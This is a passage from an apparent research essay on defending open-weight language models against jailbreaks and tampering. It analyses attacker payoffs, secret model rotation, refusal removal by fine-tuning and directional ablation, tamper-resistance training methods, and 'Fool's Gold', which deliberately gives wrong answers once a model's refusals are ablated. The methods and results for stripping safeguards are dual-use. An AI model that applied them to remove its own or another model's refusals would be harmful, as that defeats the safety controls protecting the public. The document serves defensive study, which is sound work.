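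A host could also rotate secretly among several models. This is a mixed strategy against outsiders even if they know the probabilities and have downloaded every one of the models. Suppose the host has two models, and in tests on their own copies outsiders find that suffix P always works on the first and never on the second, while suffix Q does the reverse. The protection then depends on how many attempts an outsider gets:

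| Host's policy | One attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One secret draw, then the same model | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A new draw for every prompt | 50% | 75% | 97% |

Rotation therefore works best with monitoring. If the host blocks an account after its first failed attack, the outsider's chance of success stays at 50% unless he can open another account.

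Real models share many weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller than in this example. Suppose outsiders can get each of two models to answer the same 60% of harmful requests, and for a third of those (20% of all requests) no single suffix works on both. Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula gives ½ (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5, so rotation lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 60% to 50%. Chang and colleagues found that models from different training runs on the same data mostly fail on the same prompts, so a host would probably need models that differ more than those do.

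| Source of randomness | Against an operator | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in training | none left; he has the result | none left if the service runs the published weights |
| Sampling of outputs | none left; he controls the draw | real for each attempt |
| Random changes to prompts | none left; he leaves them out | real for each attempt |
| Secret rotation among models | none; he picks the model he wants | real until the answers reveal which model is running |

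### When being seen helps

A leader who randomises is never worse off for hiding which action she drew, but she can be worse off if she also hides the probabilities. Whether she is depends on how far the follower's interests conflict with hers.

| What the follower sees | Leader's payoff in the two-by-two game | Leader's payoff in rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Her probabilities | 2.5 | 0 |
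| Her actual choice | 2 | −1 |

In the two-by-two game, the row player does better even under full exposure than under secrecy, because when the column player sees her choose D, he picks the column she prefers. In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, anything that helps him hurts her, so she never gains by showing her choice.

Han and Zhu treat the attacker and the developer as having opposed interests in jailbreaking. That seems roughly right for an attacker who is determined to cause a particular harm and has nothing to lose by trying. But attackers who do have something to lose share one interest with the developer, because both prefer no attack to a failed one.

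Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a success and loses 3 on each attempt, perhaps because he risks losing his account. A well-defended model gives him a 20% chance of success. If he can see this, his expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so he doesn't attack. If he can't see it and guesses 50%, he expects to gain 2 and attacks, and one attempt in five succeeds. In this case, the developer benefits from letting him see how good her defences are.

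This deterrence could work on outsiders, but it is much weaker against operators, whose attempts cost little more than electricity. At a cost of 0.01 per attempt, even a 1% chance of success is worth taking, and an operator can use the weights to find attacks that are more likely to succeed. He may still switch to another developer's model if it is easier to break. The first developer would count that as a success, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the harm the operator does.

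## Attackers who change the model instead of prompting it

An operator who finds a model's refusals hard to get past can change the model instead of switching to another developer's. The jailbreak games of Han and Zhu, Wen and colleagues, and Paulus and colleagues leave this out, because their attackers choose only text. A developer who plans only for prompts may publish the wrong model, as with models A and B in the first section.

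### Larger option sets

Let A_prompt be the set of all texts an attacker could type. An operator chooses from a larger set:

A = A_prompt ∪ A_edit ∪ A_train ∪ A_base

A_edit contains direct changes to the activations or weights, such as directional ablation. A_train contains fine-tuning on data the attacker picks. A_base contains uses of a base model, the pretrained version before safety training, which many developers publish alongside the finished model. An attacker can also combine options, for instance by prompting a model he has fine-tuned.

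These options depend more on being able to change the weights than on seeing them. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without showing them its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from both the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| | Can't change the weights | Can change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Can't see the weights** | outsider, who can only prompt | customer of a fine-tuning service |
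| **Can see the weights** | reader, who can search for better prompts | operator |

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data and close accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither.

### An example with three options

Suppose, using invented numbers, that full use of a model's capability for some harmful purpose is worth 10 to an attacker. Prompting succeeds 60% of the time and uses resources worth 1, so its net value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Editing the model preserves 95% of its capability and also uses resources worth 1, for a net value of 8.5. A public base model offers 80% of the capability and uses resources worth 0.5, for a net value of 7.5.

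If the developer halves the success rate of prompting, the payoff from prompting drops from 5 to 2. This doesn't affect an operator, who edits the model instead and still gets 8.5. An outsider can only prompt, so he loses 3.

| What the developer does | Prompting | Editing | Base model | Operator's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Halves the success of prompting | 2 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
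| Raises the cost of editing to 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Does both and never publishes the base model | 2 | 4.5 | none | 4.5 |

Making the safety-trained model harder to edit achieves little while the base model is public, because an attacker will switch to the base model. Better refusals start to matter against him only once editing the model and using the base model are both less worthwhile than prompting.

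### How easily fine-tuning removes refusals

Removing safety training has taken little money or data since researchers first measured it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several early results. In one, a team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and in another, a team needed only about a hundred training examples.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. A grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each model, the researchers looked for the highest-scoring attack that reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

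Every model reached at least 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Size gave no protection in a smaller trial. The same type of fine-tuning raised Llama 3 70B's score to 0.93 and the 8B version's to 0.83. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised scores, but much less.

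Without the limit on lost accuracy, the highest-scoring attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that agrees to everything but gets most answers wrong isn't much use to an attacker. With the limit, the results support the assumption that an operator can keep most of a model's capability. They don't show that 95% of it remains on the operator's own task, since a multiple-choice test may miss damage to longer work.

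Many attackers don't need to edit a model themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Uploaders add the tags, so the count doesn't measure how well each model works, but an attacker who finds one that works well only has to download it.

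### Starting from the base model

A base model has not been trained to refuse, but it has also had little training in following instructions. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 for harmfulness before any tampering, while the instruction-trained version scored 0.64. They attributed the gap to the base model's weakness at following instructions.

That disadvantage mostly disappears after fine-tuning. The base version of Qwen3-4B reached 0.89 under the most effective attack, slightly above the finished version's 0.85. Among the Llama 3 models, the finished versions usually scored higher, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests. Withholding the base model would therefore deprive an attacker of a good starting point in the Qwen family, but only of a slightly worse one in the Llama family. It would also hurt researchers and companies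 that want to do their own training.

### Worst-case tests before release

Developers have usually tested open models by measuring how often the released version refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a different test, which OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model. They trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who can't build a comparable model from scratch.

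Further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused every question. After the training, it beat the human expert baseline, a result that a developer who tested only the released version would have missed.

OpenAI then compared the retrained model with o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below the "High" risk level in both fields. The retrained gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b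 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached the High level in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This comes closer than any refusal test to solving the leader's problem, because it estimates the attacker's best response before the leader moves. The estimate is still only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was small and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under tampering as an unsolved problem.

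The comparison with other open models measures how much risk the release adds. If Vₙ is the best payoff an operator can get from all the models published so far, the added risk is Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁. OpenAI found this to be small, and the true figure may have been even smaller because it didn't retrain the rival models. But many small increases can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

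### Do tampering tests bound what prompts can do?

If fine-tuning brings out everything a model can do, no prompt should bring out more, and one such test would also cover prompting. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B. Each had undergone unlearning, in this case training meant to remove knowledge of biology with dangerous uses. They attacked every version with five prompting methods and six kinds of tampering, then measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

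| Model | No attack | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning by RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearning by ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearning by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompting attack that most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

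These are good odds for a cautious estimate, but they aren't a bound. Prompting beat the institute's attack in five cases, and it also did better on the original model (first row of the table). No theorem rules this out, because a particular fine-tuning run is just one element of A_train and may not be a good one. The 65 versions were also made from a single model by eight methods, so they amount to much less than 65 independent trials.

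Relying on the tampering result can greatly overstate the risk to a hosted service. A company that runs the version made by representation rerouting and keeps its weights private would plan for 66%, when the attackers it faces got 28% in these tests. Anyone who tested an open release only with prompts would underestimate the risk. They would think that unlearning had removed the knowledge, but Che and colleagues could recover most of it with a very short run of fine-tuning.

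### Choosing capabilities instead of refusals

If operators can easily remove refusals, the harm they can do depends mainly on what the model can still do afterwards. The developer can then limit that harm mainly by choosing which capabilities to train into the model and whether to publish the weights.

In the example, better refusals left the operator's payoff at 8.5. Now suppose the developer leaves some knowledge out of the model, so that full use of it for the harmful purpose is worth 4 instead of 10. Prompting is then worth 1.4, editing 2.8 and the base model 2.7. Every option is worth less than before, so the operator can't recover the loss by switching. He could try to teach the model the missing knowledge, which is worth doing if it costs him less than 8.5 − 2.8 = 5.7.

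Tse and colleagues build their framework on this reasoning. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model. They would permit full release only if the risk from versions that have had their safeguards removed or been maliciously retrained is also broadly acceptable. They recommend staged or restricted access at intermediate levels of risk, and no release above a red line. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model that refuses harmful requests and the same model without its safeguards grows with model size.

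The choice about release is becoming harder to avoid. Gpt-oss passed its test partly because it was less capable than the best closed models of 2025. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2, a more recent open model from Z.AI, is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to edit it.

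Withholding a model also has a downside for the developer, who loses the benefit of everything honest users would do with it. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The American developer Thinking Machines, which publishes the weights of its Inkling models, wants to avoid the dilemma by separating dangerous capabilities from general ability. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes this separation as a research question and proposes staged releases in the meantime.

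### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a capability is to remove the text that teaches it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biology relevant to weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

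The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the filtered subject that didn't list possible answers, they did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other methods but had no effect on the filtered models. An operator can remove a refusal because the knowledge behind it is still in the weights, but with a filtered model he has to supply that knowledge himself.

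How difficult this is for an attacker is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think the bottleneck is good training data, because such data is expensive to make. The dataset they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its test questions. An attacker could use that dataset for free, but a dataset of dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

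An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. A further round of safety training blocked this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. They add that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices and that the same may be true of models, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge could still be a worse assistant, even with a search engine, than one that has it. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models.

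Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text aren't reliably harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a willingness to insult or comply doesn't depend on any particular fact. Filtering may also do little to limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as finding flaws in software, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

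Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve little. OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous content on gpt-oss's data and also roughly halved several biology datasets. With safety training undone in both models, gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without halving the data. This is at most weak evidence against filtering, because a model can presumably learn a fact from half as many documents. But developers can't assume a filter has worked without testing it.

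Two results from small models are more encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which wastes less good text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes that paper's main finding on size, which is that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by inserting steps between the ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. In the example, such methods would raise the cost of restoring the missing knowledge, perhaps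 above 5.7.

### Safety pretraining under ablation

Developers can also teach safe behaviour during pretraining. Safety pretraining removes unsafe text, rewrites some of it as cautionary or educational material, labels harmful passages with tags, and adds dialogues in which a model refuses. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the resulting refusals survive directional ablation. They compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different mix of these measures, with four ordinary open models. Each of the ten models answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation.

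The version trained on filtered and rewritten text alone refused the most harmful prompts at first, but lost many of those refusals after ablation. Adding tags or refusal dialogues made refusals more durable, and the version with all the measures hardly changed. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combined measures spread the safety signal over many features, so removing one direction leaves most of it in place.

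The edit may have been weak. It removed none of Qwen3's refusals in this study, but in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removing the refusal direction made a small Qwen3 model far more compliant. The method as described also subtracts each group's own average from its activations before looking for a direction. This discards the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which Arditi and colleagues used, so the direction the method finds may have little to do with refusal in some models.

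Even a fair test of one direction would cover only a small part of A_edit, and the operator could still fine-tune the model. The result is a reason to try safety pretraining on larger models against stronger attacks, but it isn't yet grounds for a developer to treat refusals as permanent.

### What refusals are still worth

Most people who use an open model never modify it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the main worry is highly motivated attackers. Suppose the harmful help worth 10 to the attacker in the example is worth only 2 to another user, who knows no method except prompting. This user expects to gain 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 and tries it. If the developer halves the user's chance of success, the expected gain falls to −0.4 and the user gives up. Refusals also hold back outsiders, who use the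 model through somebody else's product. If many such people could each do a little harm, refusal training in an open model may prevent a good deal of it.

This user doesn't need skill if other people share their modified models. A copy that someone else has stripped of refusals keeps 95% of the capability. If finding and running it takes effort equivalent to 0.5, his expected payoff is 0.95 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.4, which is more than he could expect from prompting. Refusals then stop only people who don't know about such copies or don't bother to look for them, and the people a developer fears most are the least likely to be in that group.

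The reply is weaker for the largest models, because a free download doesn't help an attacker who lacks the hardware to run it. He has to use a company that hosts the model, and if that company serves the original weights, he has no access to them and faces the original refusals. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point therefore proposes legal obligations for hosting companies, as well as tests before release of how well a model's refusals survive ablation. Without such obligations, each company can choose whether to keep the developer's refusals or sell access to a stripped copy to anyone.

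## Training a model against the attacks expected after release

A developer who decides to publish a capable model can still try to make its safeguards harder to remove. She has to meet the anticipation condition, which means predicting what attackers will do with the weights and training the model so that those attacks achieve little. Researchers have built several training methods for this since 2024. The resulting defences tend to hold against attacks like those used in training but to fail against other kinds.

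### Two nested optimisations

Let C(θ) measure how badly a model does at ordinary work, and H(θ, a) the harm it enables under attack a. The defender's problem is

min over θ of [ C(θ) + λ · max over a in A of H(θ, a) ]

The inner maximisation finds the most harmful attack on a given model, and the outer minimisation finds the model whose most harmful attack does the least harm. This is the leader-follower solution when the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. Without C(θ), the developer could solve the problem by overwriting the weights with noise.

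Nobody can solve either part exactly for a language model, so training alternates between them. The developer runs a short simulated attack, changes θ slightly to make that attack less harmful, and repeats with the new θ. Each round needs a new attack, so in practice A contains only attacks that she can simulate with little compute.

### Latent adversarial training

An attacker's text affects a model's answer only by changing its activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore simulate attacks on the activations directly. Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. In its simplest form, a training step works like this:

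1. Find the change δ to the activations that makes the harmful answer most likely, with the size of δ limited to ε: minimise −log p_θ(ỹ | x, δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
2. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely: minimise −log p_θ(y | x, δ) over θ.
3. Train on harmless conversations as well, so that the model stays useful.

The first step is quick, as with optimised embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations at four layers, and only where the model was reading the request. They combined this with similar training on the input embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, the combination did better against text attacks than refusal training alone:

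| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model rewrites the request | 9% | 14% | 3% |
| Suffix search (GCG) | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 49% | 14% | 7% |

Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 64% to 61%. On Llama 2, the method matched or beat training against actual GCG suffixes on all but one measure and used less than 1/700 of the computation.

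None of these text attacks appeared in training, so the protection carried over from one kind of attack to another. But it isn't guaranteed to extend to directional ablation, which changes activations at every layer and token and can exceed the limit ε.

### Simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, apply the same idea to attackers who retrain the model. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats these steps:

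1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, using an attack drawn at random from a list.
2. Measure the harm the attacked copy enables, and compute how that harm would change with the copy's weights.
3. Do the same for several other attacks and average the results.
4. Change the original weights in the direction that reduces this average harm while preserving ordinary performance, and discard the copies.

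The last step approximates the gradient. If the attack shifts the weights θ by s(θ), the attacked copy has weights θ′ = θ + s(θ). An exact gradient would account for how the shift depends on θ, which takes a lot of computation. TAR treats the shift as fixed, so it applies the gradient computed at θ′ directly to θ.

TAR also replaces the maximum over attacks in the defender's problem with an average, which can be much lower. If nine attacks succeed 5% of the time and a tenth succeeds 90% of the time, the average success rate is 13.5%, but an attacker who finds the tenth succeeds 90% of the time.

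The choice of how to measure harm also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make the loss spike for the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty in the attacked copy's predictions worked better, and the simulated attacker failed throughout the run. They tested the finished safeguards against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

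SEAM, a later defence, lets the attacker retrain the model but tries to make the result useless. Let g_harm and g_ben be the gradients of the model's losses on harmful and harmless text. A small fine-tuning step of size η on harmful text changes the harmless loss by about

−η · (g_harm · g_ben)

SEAM trains the model so that its gradients on harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, so each fine-tuning step towards harmful answers raises the loss on harmless data and damages the model's general ability. An attacker who doesn't fine-tune the model avoids this damage.

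### Attacks outside the design

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against attackers who skip fine-tuning. They used directional ablation, and also wrote a compliant opening into the model's reply. The safeguards had kept success below 10% in most cases when nobody attacked the model. Ablation raised it to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the set of requests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on two of the three sets were:

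| Safeguard | First set, no attack | First set, ablation | Second set, no attack | Second set, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals only | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, which overstates what one edited model can do. A single edit, chosen using separate requests, succeeded on 58% of the first set for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

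TAR looks much better than SEAM, but it lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test to 47%, compared with 63% with SEAM and 68% with neither. The TAR model also complied with 29% of the third set of requests without any attack, compared with 7% for the ordinary model.

Kuo and colleagues then added the missing attack to training. Their method, ART, ablates the refusal direction at each layer in turn, picks the layer where this helps the attacker most, and trains the model to make harmful answers less likely after that edit. They compared it with the other defences on Llama 3.1 8B:

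| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43% | 67% |

ART helped against ablation but not against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave some protection against both, but the better attack would still succeed about two-thirds of the time. SEAM barely helped even against fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for. TAR's figure under ablation is also far above the 26% in the earlier test on the same requests, so its resistance seems to depend heavily on how researchers train and test it.

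Kuo and colleagues blame the failures on knowledge that stays in the model after safety training, a problem that filtering the pretraining data avoids.

### Varied refusal openings

A developer can try to make the refusal direction less useful to an attacker instead of training refusals to survive ablation. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the direction partly to training data in which many refusals begin with the same word.

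Suppose a training example has a refusal that begins with token r. At the model's last layer, training on that first token moves the activation in the direction

w_r − Σ p_v w_v, summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here w_v is the vector the model uses to score token v as the next word, and p_v is the probability it currently gives v. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes the activations towards the same vector, w_r, so the changes lie close to a single line, which one ablation can remove.

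Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. It is 1 if they all lie on one line and n if they spread evenly over n perpendicular directions. For the first tokens of the refusals themselves, it is

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token and 16 if 16 tokens are equally common. The activations in the model Labunets studied, a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, are far more concentrated than that, with a stable rank of around 1 to 3.

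To test the idea safely, Labunets trained this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. He stopped each run when the model first refused at least 60% of the questions, to keep the versions comparable. Versions trained with more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction removed fewer of their refusals.

A developer only has to rewrite some training examples to make the change. But the experiment covers one small model, and Labunets didn't test an attacker who removes several directions. He considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

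### Making the refusal direction harder to estimate

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go after the attacker's estimate itself. INSEP trains the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction r. Let p be an activation's component along r. The training reduces

d = (average p on harmful requests − average p on harmless requests)² / (variance on harmful + variance on harmless)

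In the earlier invented example, the averages along r were 6.4 and 1.4. If both variances are 1, then d = 5² / 2 = 12.5. Narrowing the gap between the averages from 5 to 0.5 lowers d to 0.125, and an attacker who subtracts one average from the other then finds mostly noise.

At each step, the training picks the requests that are currently easiest to tell apart, recalculates r and pushes the groups together. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests, and train it to refuse even when an attacker has begun its reply with a compliant opening. The developer does this once, before release, without seeing the attacker's requests.

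Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their combined score falls if a model gives harmful answers, refuses harmless requests, produces nonsense, dodges questions or loses general knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.799, the next best defence 0.563 and the undefended models 0.469. On Qwen2.5-7B, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1, some of the results were:

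| Defence | Harm after ablation | Harm after an automated search for the best ablation | Share of coherent replies | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.47 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 87% | 0.52 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.86 |

Latent adversarial training gave no protection against the automated search. Truong (2026) proposed another defence, AMRA, in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*. It replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes. AMRA has the lowest harm in the table, but only because the model was broken and nearly half its replies were incoherent, which a developer who measured harm alone would have missed.

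A model defended with INSEP still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average-difference direction no longer separated them better than chance, but another direction still did so almost perfectly. Ablating that other direction left harm at only 0.04, compared with 0.40 when Brugere and colleagues did the same to the undefended model. The defended model's refusals evidently no longer depended on a direction that these methods could find and remove.

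Attackers who could also choose which of the last five tokens to read activations from raised the worst harm score on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.33. A version of INSEP trained on all five positions reduced this to 0.13. The evaluation didn't include attackers who use gradients to search the defended model for new directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Fine-tuning defeated the defence, with a harm score of 0.72 compared with 0.73 for the undefended model.

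### Answers that become unreliable

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, August 2026) assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals. Russinovich trains a model to behave normally as released but to give confident, wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone has ablated its refusal direction.

The training runs the same weights with and without a simulated ablation. Under ablation, it raises the probability of answers that contain a deliberate mistake in one critical element. It also preserves the original refusals when there is no ablation, and keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. A second stage samples answers from the ablated model, has another language model judge them, and raises the probability of flawed answers relative to usable ones.

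Russinovich checked that training can tie behaviour to the attack in this way by using a harmless marker phrase in place of wrong answers. He trained two versions of Qwen3-14B to begin replies with the marker, one with the simulated ablation on and one without it. The average probability of the marker on new prompts was:

| State of the model while learning the marker | Before a real ablation | After it |
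|---|---|---|
| Simulated ablation on | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Simulated ablation off | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The ablation switched the marker on in the first version and off in the second. The experiment shows that the hidden behaviour is possible, but not whether wrong answers work as well as a marker.

Russinovich tested eight models on hazardous chemical and biological requests. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance for both effectiveness and usefulness. After ablation, between 51% and 90% of their answers contained what the judge considered a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written. For the eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was only 20%.

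Models also make mistakes without any such training, so the comparison with the ablated originals matters more than the totals:

| Model | Flawed answers, original | Flawed answers, Fool's Gold | Usable procedure from 64 answers, Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | not measured |

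The judge was a language model. A human expert who checked a sample confirmed 86% of its fatal verdicts but found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers it had passed. Applying those error rates to Qwen3-14B changes 19% and 90% to roughly 49% and 81%, so the effect remains but is about half as large.

The last column shows what an attacker can recover by asking for 64 answers and taking the most common value for each critical element. This works if the true value recurs while the errors are spread over many different values. Suppose each answer gives the true value 30% of the time and each of ten false values 7% of the time. In 64 answers, the true value appears about 19 times and each false one 4 or 5 times, so the true value wins. But if one false value appears half the time, it gets about 32 votes and wins instead. Qwen3.5-27B seems to be closer to the first case and Qwen3-14B partly in the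 second. These tests used only 24 requests per model, so the 8.3% is two requests. The same method recovered 18 of the 24 from the original Qwen3-14B.

### What the defence depends on

Fool's Gold works only if there is no public "clean twin", a version of the same model without the deceptive training. Anyone who has the clean twin can ablate that instead and get ordinary answers, so the method can't protect a model that has already been released. Publishing the base model might undermine the method in the same way, since an attacker could train the base model to follow instructions.

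The defence also depends on the attacker having no other source of correct information. When Russinovich fine-tuned the ablated Qwen3-14B on answers from a different model without safeguards, the share of flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. Fine-tuning on false answers did not repair the model. Training that rewarded the model only for complying still left more than half the answers flawed, because a confident wrong answer looks just as compliant as a right one. The defence does nothing against someone who gets past the refusals with a prompt, since the model is then still in its normal state.

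An attacker can therefore have all the weights and still not know which answers to trust, because the weights give the probability of each answer but not whether it is true. Unlike an undetectable backdoor, this defence doesn't rely on cryptography. A classifier trained on labelled answers could tell flawed answers from sound ones fairly well, but whoever labels them has to know the right answers. Discarding the flawed answers also doesn't supply correct ones.

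This makes a successful attack less useful to the attacker. Suppose a working procedure gives an attacker a benefit of 10 and trying one out takes effort equivalent to 3. With the expert's error rates, an answer from the original Qwen3-14B works 51% of the time, so the attacker gains 0.51 × 10 − 3 = 2.1 on average. An answer from the defended version works 19% of the time, so the attacker loses 1.1 on average. An attacker who knows about the defence may not bother, and one who doesn't know will probably fail. The developer can therefore disclose the defence without losing much, whereas disclosing a secret filter could help outsiders learn to avoid it.

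A wrong procedure can still be dangerous. The audit judged 6.9% of the defended models' outputs potentially more hazardous than the correct procedure, compared with 1.3% of flawed outputs from undefended models. Someone who innocently downloads a modified copy could also receive confident falsehoods. Russinovich hasn't released any of the defended models and says a release would need a clear warning.

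### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

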